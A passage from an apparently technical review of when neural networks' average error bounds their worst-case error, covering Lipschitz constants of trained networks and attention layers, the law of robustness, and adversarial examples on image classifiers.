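Stone's rates describe the best possible method, but Ding and colleagues proved in 2026 that the sup-norm error of ReLU networks fitted by least squares can shrink far more slowly, even when their average error is optimal. The conditions are again favourable: uniform inputs on the cube, bounded noise, a target with smoothness of at least 2, and networks whose weights and Lipschitz constants stay below fixed limits. For large enough networks in two or more dimensions, the largest error on the hardest target falls no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)), however smooth the targets are.

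When d = 10 and β = 10, a ReLU network of suitable size can reach an average error of about 0.01 with a million examples, again ignoring constants. Its largest error can be about 0.28, while the best method for the sup norm would reach about 0.024. Halving the network's average error takes 8 times as many examples, but halving its largest error takes at least 2,048 times as many.

The shortfall comes from the difficulty of finding an accurate network from noisy samples, since networks can approximate smooth targets well. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives the exact rate at which networks with bounded weights can approximate smooth functions in the sup norm as the networks grow. It also shows that the bound on the weights matters, because without it no finite list of functions comes close in the sup norm to every network of a given size, even if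 the outputs are confined to a fixed range.

Ding and colleagues attribute the slow rate to the kinks in ReLU networks, which limit the exponent to the Lipschitz value, 2/(d+2). Even if the average error falls as fast as n^(−1/2), the resulting bound on the largest error falls only as n^(−1/(d+2)).

They therefore study networks with smooth activation functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which have largely replaced the ReLU. They assume that the k-th derivatives of the networks stay below (Ak)^k for some constant A and every k. Under this assumption, the sup norm of the error can fall nearly as fast as the average error. If the target is built from functions of a few variables each, the rate depends on how many variables those functions take instead of on d. In their simulations, the smooth networks also do substantially better than ReLU networks.

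This result depends heavily on the assumed limit on the derivatives. Ding and colleagues prove that accurate smooth networks can satisfy such a limit on all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the cube, and then assume it on the whole cube. A narrow spike could fit inside the remaining fraction. The logarithmic factors can also be large. If k grows like ln(1/ε), the earlier inequality for k bounded derivatives gives a largest error of roughly (ln(1/ε))^(d/2) times ε, apart from constants. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.001, that factor is about 16,000.

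### Training on the worst error near each example

Imaizumi reaches Stone's rate with ReLU networks by changing what the training minimizes. Adversarial training, which developers use mainly to protect image classifiers, penalizes the largest error in a neighbourhood of each example instead of the error at the example itself. The matching measure of error is the adversarial norm:

ε_adv² = E[ max |e(x′)|², over all x′ within h of X ].

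This measure needs no smoothness assumption to control the largest error. Let x* be the input where |e| is largest. Whenever the random input X lands within h of x*, the neighbourhood of X contains x*, and the maximum inside the brackets is ‖e‖∞². At other times the maximum is at least zero. Hence

ε_adv² ≥ ‖e‖∞² × P(inputs within h of x*).

Now measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate. The neighbourhood of x* is then a cube, and even at a corner of the domain a volume of at least h^d lies inside. If the density is at least p_min, then

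ε_adv² ≥ p_min h^d ‖e‖∞².

The half-height argument needed a Lipschitz constant to show that a large error at x* implies large errors nearby. Here that constant is unnecessary because the maximum, by definition, counts even the narrowest spike across a neighbourhood of width 2h. The bound is also proportional to ε_adv itself rather than to a lower power of it, but the constant of proportionality still depends on the dimension. With uniform inputs and h = 1/8, the largest error is at most 2.8 times ε_adv in one dimension, about 1,400 times in seven and about 33,000 times in ten.

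To make ε_adv small, training would have to compare f(x′) with f*(x′) at inputs x′ that have no recorded output. Ordinary adversarial training instead uses the output Y recorded at X for every nearby x′, which treats the target as constant across the neighbourhood. Imaizumi proves that this can make the method inconsistent, meaning its error does not go to zero as the number of examples grows.

His example has two equally likely inputs, whose first coordinates are 0.3 and 0.7. The target is −1 at the first and +1 at the second, with a little noise, and h is 0.5. Both neighbourhoods contain everything with a first coordinate between 0.2 and 0.8, including the two inputs themselves. In this region the training pulls f towards −1 and +1 at once. If the constant value there is a, the mean penalty is

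((1 + a)² + (1 − a)²)/2 = 1 + a²,

which is smallest at a = 0. The fitted predictor therefore returns about 0 at both inputs and has a mean squared error of about 1. Ordinary least squares would be almost exactly right at both. The example is extreme, because the neighbourhoods are very wide and the inputs have no density, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is.

The corrected method first makes a rough estimate Ŷ of the target over the whole cube, for instance by averaging the outputs of the nearest examples. It then minimizes the mean, over the examples, of the largest value of (Ŷ(x′) − f(x′))² nearby. Imaizumi bounds the mean of ‖e‖∞² by a constant times

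h^(−d) × [ complexity term + approximation term + h^(−d) ζ² ].

The first term grows with network size and shrinks with n, and the second shrinks as the network grows. ζ is the root-mean-square, over random training sets, of the largest error of Ŷ. With a suitable network size and an accurate enough Ŷ, the total falls at Stone's rate, up to logarithmic factors.

This means that Ŷ must already converge to the target in the sup norm, and at the optimal rate, before the network's training begins. The theorem shows that a network can obtain uniform accuracy from an older method, but not that it can improve on that method. The bound for the network is much weaker than the bound for Ŷ. With h = 1/8, the last term alone allows an error of about 8ζ in one dimension and about two million times ζ in seven, ignoring the constant.

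Imaizumi compared ordinary least squares with adversarial training, with and without the correction. He used between 400 and 1,600 examples of three targets, with one, two and seven input coordinates, and estimated each largest error from 10,000 random inputs. With the correction, the largest error fell steadily as examples were added in nearly every case. Uncorrected adversarial training sometimes did as well, depending on the target. The largest error of least squares usually fell more slowly, and in some cases didn't fall at all. He didn't test the nearest-neighbour estimate by itself, so the results don't show whether the network improved on it. In seven dimensions, 10,000 random inputs could easily miss a narrow spike in the error.

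A predictor with a small sup norm of the error needs no adversarial training to withstand small changes to its input. If someone moves the input from x to x′, then

|f(x′) − f*(x)| ≤ |e(x′)| + |f*(x′) − f*(x)|.

The second term is how much the target itself changes, which no training can remove. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, prove that the best possible rate is the sum of two such terms, the ordinary sup-norm rate and the largest change that the permitted moves can cause in any target of the class. A procedure that starts from an ordinary optimal estimator achieves this rate.

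*Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) extends this to averages over inputs. It also finds how far an input must be moved before the resulting change in the target adds more error than learning from limited samples does. For a Lipschitz target and a million examples, this distance is about 0.01 in one dimension and 0.32 in ten, ignoring constants.

### Fitting the noise with narrow spikes

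A method can also have an optimal average error while its largest error never shrinks. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies predictors that fit noisy training data exactly, as large neural networks often can. At each training input, such a predictor returns the recorded output, so its error there equals the noise. With a million examples and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the largest of these errors is typically about 4.9σ and grows slowly as examples are added.

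Haas and colleagues construct predictors of this kind whose average error nevertheless falls at the best possible rate, up to logarithms. Their kernel is the sum of an ordinary smooth kernel and a very narrow one multiplied by a small number ρ. They choose the function with the smallest norm in the resulting space among all those that fit the data exactly. The narrow kernels at different training inputs barely overlap, so they can fit the noise separately at each point. The rest of the predictor is nearly the smooth function that the first kernel would give if training penalized its norm with strength ρ.

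Each spike is narrower than about n^(−2/d), so all n spikes together cover at most about 1/n of the inputs. A fresh test set as large as the training set would contain about one input from a spike, or none. The construction satisfies the density lower bound and violates only the smoothness assumption, because the derivatives grow without limit as n increases.

Wide neural networks can behave in the same way. Haas and colleagues added a sine wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100 to the ReLU, then trained a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The network fitted every point with a sharp spike and had nearly the lowest possible test error. An ordinary ReLU network fitted the same points with broad bends and had much higher average error. Removing the sine wave from the trained network removed the spikes and left the smooth part of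 the predictor.

They also prove a converse for predictors whose training error is a fixed fraction below the noise variance. If the Sobolev-type norm of such a predictor is at most a constant times that of the smoothest exact fit in a standard kernel space, its mean squared error stays above a fixed multiple of σ². The reasoning resembles the half-height argument. The predictor must miss the target by a fixed amount at a fixed fraction of the n training inputs. Because its derivatives are limited, each of these errors extends over a volume of about 1/n, so the total error doesn't shrink as n grows.

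If a predictor fits noisy training outputs with error far below the noise level and still does well on fresh examples, a developer can take this as a warning that its derivatives are probably large near the training inputs. The proof assumes a fixed dimension and either a kernel method or a network wide enough to behave like one. The fixed multiple of σ² may also become small in high dimensions, which would make the warning less reliable.

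## How smooth trained networks are

A predictor that fits noise with narrow spikes has a huge Lipschitz constant, while a predictor that closely follows a smooth target can have a small one. To bound a trained network's pointwise error from its average error, a developer needs to know how steep that network is. This is hard to determine, and published figures for the same network can differ by many orders of magnitude, depending on which quantity the researchers report.

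### True constant, layer product and sampled maximum

The true Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm at any input in the domain. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, cite a proof by Virmaux and Scaman that computing it is NP-hard. This means no known method gives the exact value for every large network in a reasonable time.

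The layer product multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers, as Berner and colleagues did for their upper bound. For a linear layer, this constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The product is easy to compute and never too small, but it can be far too high, as a network that simply returns its input shows:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

A ReLU network with two hidden units returns its input x if the weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1 and the weights out of them are also 1 and −1. Each pair of weights has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although the slope is 1 everywhere. Fifty such networks in a row still return x, but the product of all their norms is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The product is larger than the slope because it doesn't reflect the fact that one of the two hidden units in each network is always zero.

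The sampled maximum is the largest gradient norm over a finite set of inputs, often the training set. Like the largest gradients that Finlay and colleagues measured, it is only a lower bound on the largest gradient norm over all inputs.

Converting average error to pointwise error requires an upper bound on the steepness of e only throughout the ball around x₀ used in the proof, so a local constant is enough. The layer product of f plus a Lipschitz constant for the target gives such a bound. The sampled maximum can be lower than the true maximum steepness in the ball, so using it can produce an error limit that the real error exceeds.

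Khromov and Singh define an effective Lipschitz constant as the largest gradient norm in the region where the data lie and its immediate surroundings. This is close to what is needed to convert a bound on average error into a bound at every point, at least for the predictor's contribution to the steepness of the error. To estimate the constant directly in a two-dimensional toy problem, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to separate 45 points into three classes, then measured its gradient at a million points across a square of side 10.

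The last column of the table applies the cone formula to each value as if that value were the constant of e and the inputs were uniform on the square.

| Quantity | Value | Average error ε needed for a pointwise error of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled maximum (45 training points) | 135.8 | 0.00053 |
| Largest gradient at a million points | 144.2 | 0.00050 |
| Layer product | 389.1 | 0.00019 |

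For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the layer product was about 40 orders of magnitude above the sampled maximum. The layer product was already around 10²⁷ before training. The permitted mean squared error is proportional to 1/L^m, where m is the dimension of the data. Using the layer product for L instead of the sampled maximum therefore divides the permitted error by about 10¹⁰⁴⁰, even at the lowest estimate for ImageNet, m = 26.

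### Steepness during training

Networks are fairly smooth before training. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) studies ReLU networks with random weights, as they are at initialization. With one hidden layer and the usual weight scaling, the Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed positive numbers with high probability, almost regardless of the number of inputs or hidden units. For deeper networks, the paper's upper and lower bounds differ by a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

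Training then makes networks much steeper. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a set of 4,000 short signals modeled on handwritten digits. During training, the sampled maximum grew 63-fold for a network with 256 hidden units and 40-fold for one with 65,536. The layer product grew 66-fold for the smaller network and 10-fold for the larger one. The constants also rose when the networks trained on squared error instead of log loss.

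Networks can get steeper and then smoother as they grow. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the sampled maximum was 148 for a convolutional network with about 10,000 parameters, 756 for one with 39,000 and 172 for one with 153,000. The widest network, four times as wide as the steepest one, reached 106. These figures come from single runs, but Khromov and Singh found the same rise and fall across several data sets and types of network. The peak comes roughly where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. A network of that size can only just fit all the examples, while a larger one can fit them more smoothly.

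These values describe raw class scores, not probabilities. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and Khromov and Singh found that including it greatly lowered the sampled maximum. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the softmax never changes more than half as fast as its inputs. A limit on the steepness of the scores therefore gives a limit half as large for the probabilities.

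### Can a sample find the steepest place?

Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled maximum is close to the effective constant. In the toy problem, the network is steepest near the boundaries between classes. Training points also lie near those boundaries, so the gradients at those points come close to the largest value.

They also looked for steeper places in larger problems. For MNIST1D, they added the test set and a million mixtures of pairs of examples, and the maximum steepness stayed much closer to the original sampled maximum than to the layer product. Adding random noise to the inputs also changed little. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest gradients and averaged them in pairs, which shifted the distribution of gradient norms upwards by less than a factor of two.

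They also moved CIFAR-10 training images a short distance with an adversarial attack, which searches for nearby inputs with high loss. The sampled maximum rose for three of six networks, by at most 4.5% (from 123.6 to 129.1), and fell for the other three. However, the attack doesn't search for steep gradients, so it could miss steeper points.

This is good evidence that the sampled maximum follows broad trends, such as the rise during training, better than the layer product does, which was the purpose of the study. The same results are much weaker evidence for a guarantee at every input, because samples tend to miss narrow spikes. A triangular spike of height 1 and width 10⁻⁷ on [0,1] has a slope of 20 million, yet 200,000 uniformly distributed inputs have a 98% chance of all missing it.

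The toy problem does not have this difficulty only because it has two dimensions. Its million points would be 0.01 apart if evenly spaced. The same spacing in ten dimensions would take 10³⁰ points.

The ImageNet measurements also suggest that the sample did not include the network's steepest point. For ResNet18, the maximum gradient averaged 220 over random subsets of 50,000 training images, 235 for 100,000, 249 for 200,000 and 262 for 400,000. Over the full training set it was about 279, and more images would probably raise it further. Measuring gradients on the full training set takes nearly as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used subsets for ResNet50.

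A random sample of inputs can bound the probability of a large gradient. If n fresh random inputs all have gradient norms below G, then with 95% confidence, inputs with a norm above G make up at most about 3/n of the distribution. For 1.2 million inputs, that is 2.5 in a million. As with the average error, this still allows a small set of inputs where the gradient norm could be any size.

### Why self-attention has no global constant

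Most language models are transformers, whose central component, the self-attention layer, can be arbitrarily steep. The layer takes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, it returns a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products between that token's vector and the others.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs can be any size. Their argument is simplest when each token is a single number. The output for token i is

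f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with weights P_ij proportional to exp(a x_i x_j),

where a is a fixed non-zero number. If x_i = 0, all N tokens receive the same weight, 1/N, and the output is their mean. The derivative of f_i with respect to x_i is then

a × (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the derivative.

With a = 1 and three tokens with values 0, 100 and −100, the output for the token at 0 is 0, and its slope there is about 6,667. Moving this token to 0.05 raises its output to about 99, because nearly all the weight shifts to the token at 100. The slope is steep because the large value 100 enters twice, once in the dot products and once in the average, and not because of the softmax, which changes at most half as fast as its inputs.

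The constant is finite on a bounded set of inputs, though it depends on how large the inputs can be. A language model's real inputs are bounded because each token's initial vector comes from a finite table and sequence length is limited, so the theorem does not show that the model lacks a Lipschitz constant on those inputs. It does rule out a layer product that holds for all inputs, which is why Khromov and Singh give only sampled maxima for their vision transformer. Kim and colleagues also propose a version of attention that uses distances instead of dot products and has a global constant.

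### Local measurements on language models

Researchers have mostly turned to local constants for attention. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes bounds that grow with sequence length and the size of the input vectors. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) measured single attention layers and found that the local constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) on ordinary text, where n is the number of tokens. On sequences built to make the constant as large as possible, it grew like √n, which matches the theoretical worst case. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply the constant by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 in the worst case. A trained version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, behaved differently, so the n^(1/4) pattern may not hold for every trained model.

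The bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) depends on how each token spreads its attention. The one-dimensional formula gives a reason to expect this. Away from x_i = 0, the formula's variance is computed with the attention weights, so it is close to zero when nearly all the weight falls on one token. Steep places occur where attention is split between tokens with very different values.

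Measurements on whole models are rarer. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports how a language model responds to small changes in a 4,096-number encoding of the prompt "The capital of France is". A tiny change in the most sensitive direction grows 615-fold, and one in the second most sensitive direction grows 387-fold. In the least sensitive direction, a change shrinks to about three billionths of its size. *Chaos in reason* (2026) examines the layers of a language model separately and finds that small changes grow through the middle of the network and shrink in the last few layers.

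The figure of 615 comes from one prompt, so it is only a lower bound on the constant. It also depends on the scale of the encoding, so it isn't comparable with the figures for image classifiers. The uneven response is more relevant to the conversion, because the cone formula assumes that e may change at its fastest rate in every direction. If e is steep in only a few directions, a large error at x₀ extends much farther in all the others, and the ball mass underestimates its effect on the average error. Using this in a bound would require proof that the same directions stay flat throughout the neighbourhood, which derivatives at a single prompt can't provide.

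*Numerical Instability and Chaos* also found that rounding matters at very small scales. When two next words were almost equally likely, microscopic changes to the encoding repeatedly and erratically flipped the model's choice. The distance at which the flipping began varied only threefold between directions, although the sensitivities varied by six orders of magnitude.

Because of rounding, the function a computer evaluates has tiny jumps. These matter little for a predicted probability. If rounding adds at most δ to any change in e, the half-height argument still works with η − δ in place of η. The argument does not cover a predictor that returns only its most likely word, because a tiny change in probability can change its answer to a different word.

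### The law of robustness

How steep a network must be also depends on what its developer asks of it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit for predictors that fit noisy data too closely. Suppose there are n training examples with d input coordinates, and the noise in the outputs has variance σ². A predictor equal to the target would have a mean squared training error of about σ². If a predictor with p parameters has a training error of at most σ² − τ, for some positive τ, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

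(τ/σ) × √(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. This carries over to the error function. By the same reasoning as for a steep target and a flat predictor, L is at least L_f − L_f*, so a steep predictor of a smooth target has a steep error.

The theorem has several assumptions. The outputs lie between −1 and 1 and contain real noise. The parameters have limited size, and a small change in them changes the predictor only a little. The dimension must be large enough relative to the other quantities. The most restrictive assumption is isoperimetry, which means that for any function g with Lipschitz constant L and any t,

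probability that |g(X) − mean of g| ≥ t is at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant. In other words, a smooth function of a random input is nearly always close to its mean. The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius 1 has this property in high dimensions. The theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, as long as there are not too many components for the number of examples.

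The idea of the proof is to count functions. Let the outputs be +1 or −1 at random, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. Because its values cluster around their mean, it can't be near +1 on one large set of inputs and near −1 on another. At least one of these sets has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²). The chance that this function fits all n random outputs is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). With p parameters of limited size there are only about exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is at most about

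exp(p − nd/L²),

which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

MNIST has n = 60,000 and d = 784, so for a network with p = 200,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 15. If the constants and τ/σ were all 1, the output could swing from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.13. Lowering √(nd/p) to 1 would take nd parameters, or about 47 million. Roughly that many are also enough, since Bubeck and Sellke build a smooth exact fit with n(d + 1) parameters by placing a gentle bump at each training input. Random inputs in high dimensions are so far apart that each bump reaches zero before the next input.

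Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained networks on MNIST to resist small changes to the images. Accuracy on altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784, the law would require between one and ten million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, while networks trained to resist such changes had 0.1 to 1 billion at the time. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative because the effective dimension and the noise level are both guesses.

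The law also fits loosely with the CIFAR-10 measurements. Going from 39,000 to 153,000 parameters halves √(nd/p), while the sampled maximum fell to less than a quarter. But Khromov and Singh had added no noise to those labels, and a lower limit can't explain why a network ends up as smooth as it does. Geuchen and colleagues stress that the law shows only that small networks can't be smooth if they fit the noise, not that large ones are smooth. The law also doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the error falls below the noise level.

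A function can be this steep in places even when its average gradient is small. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its mean squared gradient is exponentially small in d.

### Dropping isoperimetry

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, assume only that inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin. Smooth functions may then vary much more between typical inputs, and the limit drops to order τ√(n/p), without the factor of √d. The table shows the limits for 60,000 examples, omitting constants, logarithms and factors involving τ and σ.

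| Parameters p | Isoperimetry, d = 784 | Isoperimetry, d = 15 | Any bounded distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 200,000 | 15 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 47,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that p of order n may be enough for a smooth fit on some distributions. Their theorem allows this but doesn't prove it for any particular data set.

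They also prove a limit that no number of parameters can remove. For any predictor whose training error is below the noise level by τ, in three or more dimensions, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order

τ n^(1/d).

With more examples in the same space, neighbouring inputs get closer together, but their noise still differs, so a predictor that fits the noise must change quickly between them. For a million examples, n^(1/d) is 100 in three dimensions but only about 1.02 in 784. Fitting the noise therefore requires a steeper predictor in low dimensions, even though the cone formula is far more favourable there.

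The constants in this theorem are too weak for practical use. Its explicit limit is at most n^(1/d)/768, which is less than 0.003 for 60,000 examples in 15 dimensions.

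## Adversarial examples as evidence against the assumptions

A neural network can classify nearly all test images correctly and still misclassify images very close to most of them. An attacker finds these mistakes by changing an image slightly, usually in the direction that raises the loss fastest, until the predicted class changes. The change is too small to alter the correct label. These altered images, called adversarial examples, are some evidence that trained networks violate the assumptions behind the pointwise bounds, but an adversarial example alone doesn't show which assumption fails, or whether any does.

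### The inference, premise by premise

Let x be an input and x + δ a slightly changed version of it. Suppose the change moves the predictor's output by Δ and leaves the target as it was. Then

e(x + δ) − e(x) = f(x + δ) − f(x),

so the error function also changes by Δ, and its local Lipschitz constant near x is at least Δ/‖δ‖.

Suppose the average error ε is small but the pointwise error η at x + δ is large. By the half-height argument, random inputs must then rarely land within η/(2L) of x + δ. The error function may be so steep that the ball of this radius is tiny, or the density near x + δ may be low. The inputs may also have so many dimensions that a ball of moderate size holds almost no probability even at an ordinary density. In that last case, every assumption can hold, and the bound is too weak to rule out the error.

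For images, the bound is certainly too weak. In the usual attack on CIFAR-10, each of the 3,072 values may change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the full amount, the image moves a distance of 1.74, and a slope of only 0.57 is enough for a predicted probability to fall from 1 to 0. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports a mistake only 0.159 away from one CIFAR-10 image. A fall from 1 to 0.5 over that distance takes a slope of about 3.

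Even if images were spread uniformly over a unit cube with 26 dimensions, the upper nearest-neighbour estimate for CIFAR-10, a cone of height 0.5 and slope 3 would add only about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ to the mean squared error. Real classifiers have far larger average errors. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports 93.8% test accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If that network were certain of every answer, its mean squared error would be about 0.06, and the half-height inequality would allow an error of 1 at any input whose surrounding ball held less than a quarter of all images.

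So adversarial examples on images don't contradict the bound. They have still taught researchers a good deal about smoothness, density and dimension.

### Class separation

The steepness of e might come from the target. If two classes of images blended into each other, the right answer would jump between nearly identical images, and no continuous predictor could be accurate on both sides of the jump. Yang and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each image is from the nearest image of a different class. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, which is also the measure of change used in the usual attacks.

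| Images | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius | First distance divided by attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

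The figures exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every collection, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack radius.

Yang and colleagues then prove that a smooth and accurate classifier exists for such data. For two classes, yes and no, that lie at least 2r apart, let

f(x) = (distance from x to the nearest no − distance from x to the nearest yes) / (2r).

Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At a yes image, the distance to the nearest yes is zero and the distance to the nearest no is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving less than r from that image changes f by less than 1, so f stays positive. f therefore has the correct sign at every image and everywhere within r of it. For CIFAR-10, r is about 0.106, more than three times the attack radius.

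Trained networks are much less smooth. Yang and colleagues searched around each test image for the steepest change in the network's outputs, summed over all classes, then averaged these values across the images.

| Images | Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean local steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
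| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

TRADES is a training method that penalizes changes in the output near each training image. In these experiments, methods that made networks smoother also made them more robust, but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The steepness is measured per unit of the largest pixel change. The Euclidean distance between two CIFAR-10 images can be up to 55 times their largest pixel difference, so a steepness of 426 corresponds to a slope of at least 7.7 per unit of Euclidean distance.

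Most of the remaining roughness appeared near images outside the training set. With adversarial training, the CIFAR-10 network resisted the attack on about 93% of its training images but on only 43.5% of test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle, and that the training methods of the time failed to generalize. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack to 52.3% and lowered the steepness to 8. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes the importance of the amount of training data.

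### When a predictor is too smooth

The separation argument assumes that the right answer stays the same everywhere within r of an image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on MNIST. The researchers made limited changes to handwritten digits, using digits of other classes as a guide, and asked people what they saw. They counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

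With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, 37% of automated attempts and 88% of handmade ones succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues then tested the altered digits on a network that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87% of the original test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. Because the target changed while the predictor stayed the same, the error function changed by as much as the target did. As noted earlier, flattening f can't make e flat where f* is steep.

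Half the smallest distance between MNIST classes is about 0.37, so the theorem by Yang and colleagues doesn't cover a radius of 0.4. But at a radius of 0.3, which it does cover, people still saw a new digit in 21% of automated attempts. People's boundaries between digits are evidently closer to some images than the gaps in the data suggest. When the gaps between classes are wide, a smooth predictor can be right on the recorded images, but it may still be wrong on some recognizable images between them.

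Choosing a smaller radius doesn't fully solve this problem, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images look. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple. They also added random noise to the original photograph, with the same total size as the pineapple change, and the result still plainly showed a goldfinch. Any single radius large enough to cover the noisy image would also cover the pineapple image, where the answer should change.

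### Errors on and off the data surface

The density assumption fails if adversarial examples lie where ordinary inputs never occur. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) examined this using artificial images, for which they knew the exact surface on which the data lie. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. The researchers attacked networks trained on these images, changing each pixel by up to 0.3. For each adversarial example, they then searched for the closest image that the program could have drawn with the same letter and font.

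The closest image was almost always the unaltered original, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the data surface. Stutz and colleagues found the same pattern for handwritten characters, although they had to approximate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

These altered images lie outside the support, so only the Lipschitz constant limits the error there, and the limit is loose. If all 784 pixels change by 0.3, the image moves a distance of 8.4, and a slope of 0.12 is enough to produce an error of 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that many directions lead off a low-dimensional surface. For a 26-dimensional surface in the space of CIFAR-10 images, there are 3,046 independent directions off the surface at every point. A network can classify points on the surface well and still be wrong just beside it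 in many of these directions.

Mistakes also occur on the surface. In images of letters, Stutz and colleagues found them by adjusting the letter's position, angle and other settings instead of its pixels. For handwritten characters and clothing, they adjusted the inputs of a network trained to generate similar images. These attacks were harder to carry out, and they changed the images in meaningful ways, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

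Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the test error fell with more training data, attacks along the surface succeeded less often, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before unless the networks had adversarial training. We would expect this difference from the pointwise bounds, because a lower average error limits mistakes only where inputs occur. The experiments used small networks and simple images, and the relationship between test error and the success of attacks along the surface was weaker for clothing, where the generated images were less faithful.

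Adversarial training partly fixes the density problem by adding off-surface inputs to the training data. It also gives the network more to learn, and on the artificial letters it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

### Two spheres with a known density

Low density can't explain every adversarial example. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first released as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues found them in data with a uniform density. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions, drawn uniformly from one of two spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, each chosen with equal probability. The task is to tell which sphere the point is on. A smooth predictor can do this perfectly, since the answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

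Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere, so with 95% confidence its error rate on either sphere was below about 3 in 10 million. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere. On the inner sphere, the attack reached misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

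These mistakes don't require a steep network. A predicted probability that rises from 0 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.18 has an average slope of 2.8. But only about 10⁻³⁷⁴ of the inner sphere lies within 0.18 of any given point, so the Lipschitz bound can't exclude such a mistake at any measurable ε. The density is as favourable as it could be, so the high dimension alone makes the bound useless. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack stopped finding mistakes, although it could have missed some.

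They also trained a simpler network, which made it possible to see exactly where the mistakes lay. After a rotation of the input, this network places a point on the inner sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1.

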